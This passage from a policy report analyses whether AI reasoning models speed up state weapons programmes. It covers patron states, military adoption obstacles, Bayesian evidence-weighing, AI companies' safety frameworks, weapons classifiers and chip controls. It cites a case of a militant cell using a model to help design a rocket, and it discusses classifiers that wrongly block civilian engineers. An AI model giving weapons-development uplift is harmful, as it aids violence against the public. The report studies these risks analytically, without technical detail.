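The objection is therefore strongest for weapons that depend heavily on software and for equipment that an actor already makes or maintains. It is weakest for a first attempt at something physically difficult, where there is no production line to improve and little data for a model to use.

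### Patron states

A state without an arms industry can borrow one. Its patron may sell or give it finished weapons, or supply parts, designs and training.

Supplying finished weapons is the quickest solution, but even these take time to put into use. In May 2023 the United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and top Ukrainian pilots soon began training. Steckler notes that the first aircraft arrived in August 2024, fifteen months after the agreement, and that Ukraine could fly them consistently only after several more months and some crashes linked to pilot error. Ukraine did not have to design or build the aircraft, but it still needed spares, maintenance and training, which its patron could have withheld.

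Help with building a weapon takes longer and is easier to lose. The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers and supplied a reactor, but broke its promise to provide a prototype bomb and withdrew its experts in 1960. China tested its own bomb four years later. American officials have said that China later gave Pakistan a complete, proven design, which Pakistan still took several years to master. Documents from a patron have much the same limits as stolen ones, but the patron's engineers can pass on what the documents leave out if they stay.

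War also spreads know-how between groups. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge. It also cites Mexican cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, although the attacks were already increasing before those reports. So far, groups have passed on human skills, and there is little evidence that AI can replace the years it takes to train a proxy force.

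The objection about patrons is the broadest of the three, because patrons can supply almost any kind of system, including fighters and air defences that the recipient could never make. It is also in one way the weakest, because a state that receives finished missiles does not need a model to design them, so the model's uplift may be small. If AI helped the patron build more missiles to give away, both would gain, but AI's direct effect would be on the patron's production.

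### Eight obstacles in the American military

A state that owns the factories may still use AI poorly. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, interviewed officials, manufacturers and Ukrainian soldiers for a case study of autonomous drones that examines what slows the American military's adoption of AI. The last column of the table gives Steckler's view of what would happen in a total war against an opponent such as China.

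| Obstacle | Evidence from drones | Would a major war remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Models that recognise objects perform about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | Partly |
| Culture | The Army paired Shadow drones with Apache helicopters until 2025, though units had begun leaving the drones at home | Yes, after early resistance |
| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised several thousand drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Mostly |
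| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Mostly |
| Industry | American makers rely on China for batteries and rare earths | Partly, since new sources take years |
| Testing | The Fire Scout helicopter drone flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019 | Partly |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship's captain put off an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat | Only slowly |
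| Oversight | Pilots waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire, depending on the war | Partly |

Better reasoning would help directly with the first obstacle, and perhaps with paperwork in several others. It would have done little for the Apache crews, whose Shadow drones took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather the helicopters could handle. The Army persisted with the idea for about a decade, and officers had few ways to report that it was failing.

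Replicator raises a more serious problem for the claim about large defence industries. Most of the drones it delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. A Ukrainian producer with a British partner beat American companies in a later Pentagon drone competition, finishing more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. Ukraine has a far smaller defence industry than the United States, but it urgently needed such drones. The size of an industry is evidently a poor guide to how quickly it can turn a new technology into something soldiers want.

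Some of the delay is useful. Ukraine has cut its approval process for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, because a cheap drone that fails is no great loss. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told Steckler. Users of an expensive system can't do that. The THAAD missile defence system failed tests for years in the 1990s, which its manufacturer attributed to rushed development and poor quality control, and the Army did not receive it until 2008. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing, and criticises a 2025 order that cut the staff of its testing office by almost three quarters.

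Software has spread much faster. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's internal generative AI platform reached 1.7 million active users in about six months, more than 42% of the defence workforce. The paper's author works for a Google division that supplies the platform, and the number of users does not measure how much better they work. Still, the rollout shows that a huge bureaucracy can give people a new tool quickly when nobody has to build hardware or rewrite tactics.

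Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view of AI in general in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call the technology transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. The American military fits this fairly well. Its staff got access to leading models within months, while drones that depend on new factories, training and doctrine are taking years. Shipyard engineers can likewise get access to a model much faster than the yard can build a ship.

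### How China and Russia compare

The evidence on America's rivals is thinner, and much of it comes from American observers. Nobody publishes an account of Chinese or Russian weapons programmes as detailed as GAO's.

Russia quickly mass-produced cheap drones. It gained an early advantage with small piloted drones, and later with ones that trail a fibre-optic cable, while some Ukrainian leaders still thought such weapons too primitive. It now makes millions of uncrewed systems a year. But it uses cheap Chinese parts, gets American processors for onboard AI through grey-market suppliers, and has coerced young African women into assembling drones, according to Steckler. Russia's industry can therefore expand production of a simple design very fast, as long as it can get the parts. Under the industrial dependency hypothesis, Russia's weak civilian technology sector should give it more trouble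 with anything that requires many AI engineers.

China's position in drones is almost the reverse of America's. It makes the batteries, motors and cheap chips that others have to buy, and Steckler thinks it has invested in the means to spread technology, which the United States struggles to do. If a model helped a Chinese engineer improve a drone, manufacturers could get the parts for a million of them within China.

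China has had more difficulty with complex systems, both in making them and in understanding how to use them. A 2026 study for a US Air Force research institute, reported in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), found that Chinese assessments of American stealth often differ from how the technology works and how pilots use it. The American advantage came from combining stealth with tactics and other aircraft, so China might copy the aircraft perfectly and still get less out of it. The study's judgement deserves some caution because the institute belongs to the service that flies the aircraft and is assessing a rival, but it matches what the Gillis say about knowledge spread across many people.

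Bajema and Zarka expect every state to have some trouble of this kind, because AI specialists and weapons engineers usually work in separate institutions and in different ways.

A large state that adopts AI slowly gains less, but it may still gain more than a small state. In the earlier example, the large state gained 500 guided missiles a year and the small one 40. Obstacles would have to reduce the large state's gain by more than 92% before the small state gained more missiles. The defence industries of the United States and China are much closer in size, so a far smaller difference in how quickly they adopt AI could decide which gains more.

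## Weighing the evidence and acting on it

A government that suspects a rival of using AI to speed up its weapons programmes will usually have to rely on benchmark scores, journal papers and a few intelligence reports. It will seldom have stronger evidence, such as a controlled trial or a captured missile, and it may have to decide on export controls before it gets any.

### Six kinds of evidence

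The table lists kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, by how much each should change an analyst's view of whether reasoning models have made a state militarily stronger. An "innocent explanation" is a reason the same evidence could appear even if the models made no real difference.

| Evidence | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High scores on general benchmarks | Developers tuned the model to public problems | Use unpublished problems |
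| High scores on tests in the weapon's own field | Ordinary optimisation software would have done as well, or the simulator is too simple | Give engineers and standard software the same tasks, and build some of the designs |
| Records of military use | The staff could have done the work anyway, or they mention AI to win funding | Compare the unit's output before and after |
| A controlled trial with engineers | The task suits the model, and the hours saved were not delaying anything | See whether the next stage of a real programme starts sooner |
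| Shorter development times than in comparable programmes | A higher budget, espionage or better simulation codes | Match the programmes on all three |
| A fielded system traced to a model's help | The engineers would have found the same solution | Examine dated design records from before and after they asked the model |

General benchmarks are the weakest evidence because a model's score is the same whichever country downloads it. Tests in the weapon's own field are better, mainly for tracking a trend. Anthropic uses its simulated drone tests to show how fast models are improving, and its misuse cases to argue that the threat is real.

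A controlled trial establishes cause better than a comparison of whole programmes, because random assignment accounts for budgets, espionage and other differences between the groups. It still ranks below such a comparison because it usually measures only hours on a task. But in a comparison of programmes, those differences could also explain the result, so a careless one is worth less than a good trial.

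Suppose a state gives a model to some of its missile teams, and their average development time falls from 60 months to 45. Over the same period, similar teams without the model go from 60 months to 52 because the ministry has raised everyone's budget and bought a faster computer. The best estimate of the model's effect is then 15 − 8, or 7 months, which is less than half of the 15-month fall. This estimate is right only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the model. If the ministry gave the model to its best teams first, 7 months is probably too high.

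Gains from better simulation codes are easy to mistake for gains from better AI models because laboratories often get the new codes and models at about the same time. Los Alamos, for instance, put OpenAI's models on its newest supercomputer. Engineers there could separate the two effects by repeating an old design problem with the new computer and codes but without the AI model.

Espionage is harder to rule out. Two teams in the same country may have equal budgets while only one has a foreign rival's drawings. A close resemblance to the foreign weapon would suggest espionage, as would evidence of a theft shortly before the work sped up. Sometimes the causes can't be separated, because engineers may use an AI model to make sense of stolen plans.

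A fielded system with good design records is the strongest evidence, but it is a single success, so an analyst can't infer from it how many other projects used the same model and failed. The Yemeni cell's rocket is the closest public case, and as far as Anthropic knows, the cell never fielded it.

The strongest evidence also tends to come last. At the average pace of major American programmes, a weapon begun when o1-preview came out would arrive around 2035. Analysts could learn something much sooner from shorter projects, such as software updates and cheap drones. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on science and called for large, careful studies, particularly of reasoning models.

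### Updating a belief

Bayes' rule is a way to work out how much each new piece of evidence should change a belief. An analyst first has to say what the belief is. Here "substantial uplift" will mean that reasoning models have shortened a state's weapons programmes by at least a fifth. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

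new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if uplift is substantial, divided by the probability of seeing it if uplift is not substantial.

Suppose the analyst starts with a 30% probability that uplift is substantial, which gives odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Some papers then show military researchers using reasoning models. The analyst thinks such papers would be 60% likely if uplift were substantial and 50% likely if it were not, since researchers write about fashionable tools either way. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, which raises the odds to 0.51 and the probability to only 34%.

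Next, the analyst learns that the state's development times have fallen relative to those of matched programmes elsewhere. This would be 40% likely with substantial uplift and 10% likely without it, a likelihood ratio of 4.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.43 | 30% |
| Papers show military use | 1.2 | 0.51 | 34% |
| Then development times fall against matched programmes | 4 | 2.06 | 67% |
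| Or they do not fall | 0.67 | 0.34 | 26% |

The last row uses the same assumptions. If a fall in development times is 40% likely with uplift and 10% likely without it, then no fall is 60% likely with uplift and 90% likely without it. Seeing no fall lowers the belief in uplift by much less than seeing a fall raises it, because development times would often not fall even if the uplift were real.

The ratio of 4 depends on how well the comparison programmes are matched. If the state had also doubled its weapons budget and the comparison programmes had not, a fall might be 30% likely without any uplift. The ratio would then be 1.33, and the belief would rise only from 34% to 41%.

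People who disagreed at the start will still disagree after seeing the evidence. The papers and the fall in development times would move a sceptic from 10% to 35%, and someone who began at 50% to 83%.

### Independence and double counting

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether uplift is substantial. Among states with substantial uplift, those whose researchers publish such papers must be neither more nor less likely than the others to have falling development times. The same must hold among states without substantial uplift.

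A large new budget could easily break this assumption, because it would pay for both more research papers and faster programmes. Suppose that, where the papers have appeared, development times have a 45% chance of falling with uplift and an 18% chance without it. The second ratio is then 2.5 instead of 4, and the final belief is 56% instead of 67%.

Counting the same evidence several times causes a larger error. The Reuters review of Chinese papers, AsiaOne's version of it and Cheung's analysis cover mostly the same papers. An analyst who applied the ratio of 1.2 once for each of these three sources would reach 43% instead of 34%. One who applied it to each of the 80 or so papers and patents would multiply the odds by about two million and become practically certain, even though the evidence should hardly have changed the belief.

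To avoid this, the analyst can trace every report to its origin and use one ratio for each origin. Eighty papers deserve only a little more weight than one, because many of them come from researchers who have the same incentives and use the same few models.

### What a decision requires

How sure a government or company needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let *C* be the cost of a restriction and *H* the harm it would prevent if uplift is substantial. If the restriction costs the same either way and prevents nothing when uplift is small, it is worth having when the probability of substantial uplift, *p*, satisfies

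p > C / H

The figures below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented if uplift is substantial | Belief needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch for weapons work and share the findings | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Block weapons requests on one company's models | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| Cut off most of a rival's access to advanced chips | 40 | 50 | 80% |

Only watching is worthwhile at 34%, and blocking is also worthwhile at 67%, but the evidence doesn't justify the cut-off at either level. Different invented costs would change these answers. An easily reversed restriction can be worth trying at a lower level of belief, because its cost stops when the government or company withdraws it.

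The table also shows when better evidence is worth gathering. A study of development times would move the analyst's estimate from 34% to either 67% or 26%. That could change the decision about blocking, but not the decision to watch, which is right at both levels, or the decision about chips, which requires 80%.

Waiting for certainty is risky as well. Pruet and colleagues point out that security planners have experienced only historical rates of scientific progress. If AI greatly speeds up science, the seemingly cautious assumption that little has changed becomes more dangerous each year. But overestimating a rival can also be dangerous. Pruet and colleagues warn that uncertainty about whether an opponent is about to gain an advantage can make preventive war attractive.

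### Help to states in the companies' safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish frameworks describing which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards. These frameworks largely determine which kinds of help with weapons programmes the companies test for before releasing a model.

Anthropic once had a threshold specifically for help to states, which dated from March 2025 according to the company's record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied it to models that could substantially improve how "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A new weapon design, a much faster process or a dramatic reduction in technical barriers could each be enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic expected models that met it to need stronger protection against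 misuse and theft, but had not yet specified that protection.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since July no longer includes that threshold. Two others cover part of what it covered, but nuclear weapons are no longer included. One concerns new chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of world-leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities, a description that some state programmes would fit.

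The other threshold is for models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. It most closely matches the claim about large defence industries, because Anthropic lists weapons development as one of the fields where such models could upset the balance of power. But for now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which it finds easier to assess. It will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly helps to double the pace of AI progress, so a model might make missile engineers twice as fast without meeting either condition.

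Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the company dropped nuclear and radiological risks in February 2026 without explaining why. They suggest it may now think these risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe. The same rewrite removed an implied promise to pause development if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable, and moved protection against theft by states from the company's commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. The change to theft protection could matter a great deal for weapons work, since a state that stole a model could run it without Anthropic's safeguards.

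Removing a threshold that nobody can test has some merit. To find out whether a model substantially helps an expert state team, Anthropic would need such a team, secret problems and a comparison group. Williams and Freund also mention Anthropic's argument that its old policy created a bad incentive, because announcing that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. They first reacted negatively to the rewritten policy, but came to prefer honesty about constraints to promises that the company would not keep.

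OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It lists nuclear and radiological weapons only as a research category, which means OpenAI studies the danger but has set no thresholds for it. The danger it describes is help that speeds up access to a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected", which fits a secret programme better than an established nuclear power.

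Conventional weapons are on neither list. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it has a plausible path to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Faster missile development could contribute to harm on that scale in a war. But the risk must also be measurable, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. An arms build-up fits this last criterion poorly because it takes years and rivals can respond to it.

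OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, puts minor uplift to experts in its lowest CBRN tier. For nuclear weapons, it refers to barriers such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, so in the terms used above, it acts on a fairly low *p*. It has no threshold for missiles or drones, so it has no such rule for them.

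These rules may change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the highest level for cybersecurity.

In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum capability needed. The latest version was published in April 2026. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, its misuse risks include CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The analysis does not list conventional weapons among them.

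All three frameworks therefore concentrate on sudden catastrophes, and they don't easily cover a state that gradually builds better missiles. A company may also regard helping some states as a legitimate service. OpenAI, for example, supplies the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so it could hardly treat all help to state weapons programmes as a danger.

### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

A company can restrict weapons work without a formal threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had introduced new classifiers, programs that detect and block requests related to weapons development, after finding that people had used Claude for such work. The evidence for the classifiers therefore comes from records of use and tests in the field, the second and third weakest kinds in the ranking. Anthropic expects the classifiers to be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian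 uses, but it prefers to start with them and improve them over time.

Because weapons work is rare, a classifier meant to block it can block far more civilian work. Suppose that 100 out of a million engineering conversations concern weapons, and that a classifier blocks 90% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will block 90 weapons conversations and almost 10,000 civilian ones, or about 111 civilian conversations for each weapons one. A firm that makes crop-spraying drones could be blocked often, since its control software has much in common with a weapon's.

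A second check can reduce the number of civilian conversations blocked. In its 2024 plans for CBRN safeguards, Anthropic described a system in which a small model scans conversations and a stronger one examines anything suspicious. If a second check cleared 95% of the civilian conversations and 5% of the weapons ones, about 500 and 86 would remain blocked, or roughly six civilian conversations for each weapons conversation. Anthropic also exempts some trusted users from its chemical and biological classifiers. Exempting trusted engineers in a similar way would reduce the harm further, though established firms would probably find it easier to prove their identity than new companies or students.

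Anthropic's classifiers will have inconvenienced civilian engineers for very little benefit if AI models turn out to give weapons developers only slight help. If the help is substantial, the classifiers could hold back actors like the Yemeni cell that depend on a commercial service, but they would do much less against a large state that runs models on its own networks.

### Remote access to advanced chips

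Chip controls target such states. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to work with Nvidia chips they could not import.

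The case for such controls is that more computing power produces better models, and better models produce better weapons. The first claim has good support, although Pruet and colleagues note that better algorithms have also brought very fast progress. They leave open whether computing power will become a decisive resource for states. The second claim depends on the same incomplete evidence of uplift as everything else in this report. Anthropic supports protecting democracies' lead in chips, arguing that this can slow AI development in authoritarian states.

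*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If each release were still as close to the best American models as before, the newest Moonshot model would be six months old on average instead of three, and a weapons programme that relied on it would lose about three months.

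The effect would be much larger if the shortage slowed progress itself. If Moonshot needed a year to make the improvements it now makes in six months, it would fall another six months behind every year. After four years it would be two years further behind. An analyst judging the rule should therefore look at how good the next few Chinese models are, as well as when they appear.

A government can also give its weapons laboratories first claim on scarce computing power, so that civilian companies bear most of the shortage. Pruet and colleagues propose a measure called compute mobilisation latency, the time between a government's decision to use computing power for national purposes and its availability. A state that could redirect computing power within a week might protect its weapons work from controls that badly hurt its civilian AI industry.

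| Measure | Evidence behind it | If uplift proves small | If uplift proves large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks without a conventional weapons threshold | Threat models for sudden catastrophes | Companies avoid needless tests | They may release a model that greatly helps missile programmes without crossing a threshold |
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers | Misuse cases and simulated tests | Civilian engineers lose useful help | Small groups lose help, but states can use their own models |
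| The chip rule | The effect of computing power on models, plus incomplete evidence of uplift | Data centres lose business and Chinese civilian firms lose computing power | China's programmes slow down, by months or by much more |

### The case against restrictions

A restriction may do the most harm to engineers who have no other source of help. Many civilian teams in poorer countries resemble the team without a specialist in the earlier comparison, for which the choice of model mattered most. Wrongly blocking a request about a bridge or an irrigation pump hurts these teams far more than it hurts a large company with its own experts.

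Open-weight models also make a block less effective. In the same comparison, blocking the closed model would remove only a quarter of the first team's uplift. If open-weight models provided half the help that the invented block was meant to prevent, the harm prevented would fall from 12 to 6. That only equals the cost, so the block would have no net benefit even if substantial uplift were certain.

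This objection is weaker for difficult work, where open-weight models are further behind, and for groups that lack the computers or skill to run a large model themselves. But open-weight models are improving, and nobody can recall one after people have downloaded it. Anthropic calls for urgent research into making them safer.

One company acting alone can lose its customers to others without making anyone safer. Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer committing to every safeguard regardless of what its competitors do. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own models add little, its policy requires it to publish a comparison with competitors and explain the benefits. If that reason plays a major role in the decision, the board and an independent trust that helps oversee the company must also approve.

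Blocking also reduces what outsiders can learn. If Anthropic had stopped the Yemeni cell at its first request, the cell might have switched to an open-weight model, and the company might never have found out about the rocket. But a company that watches an account to learn more may also be helping the people behind it build a weapon.
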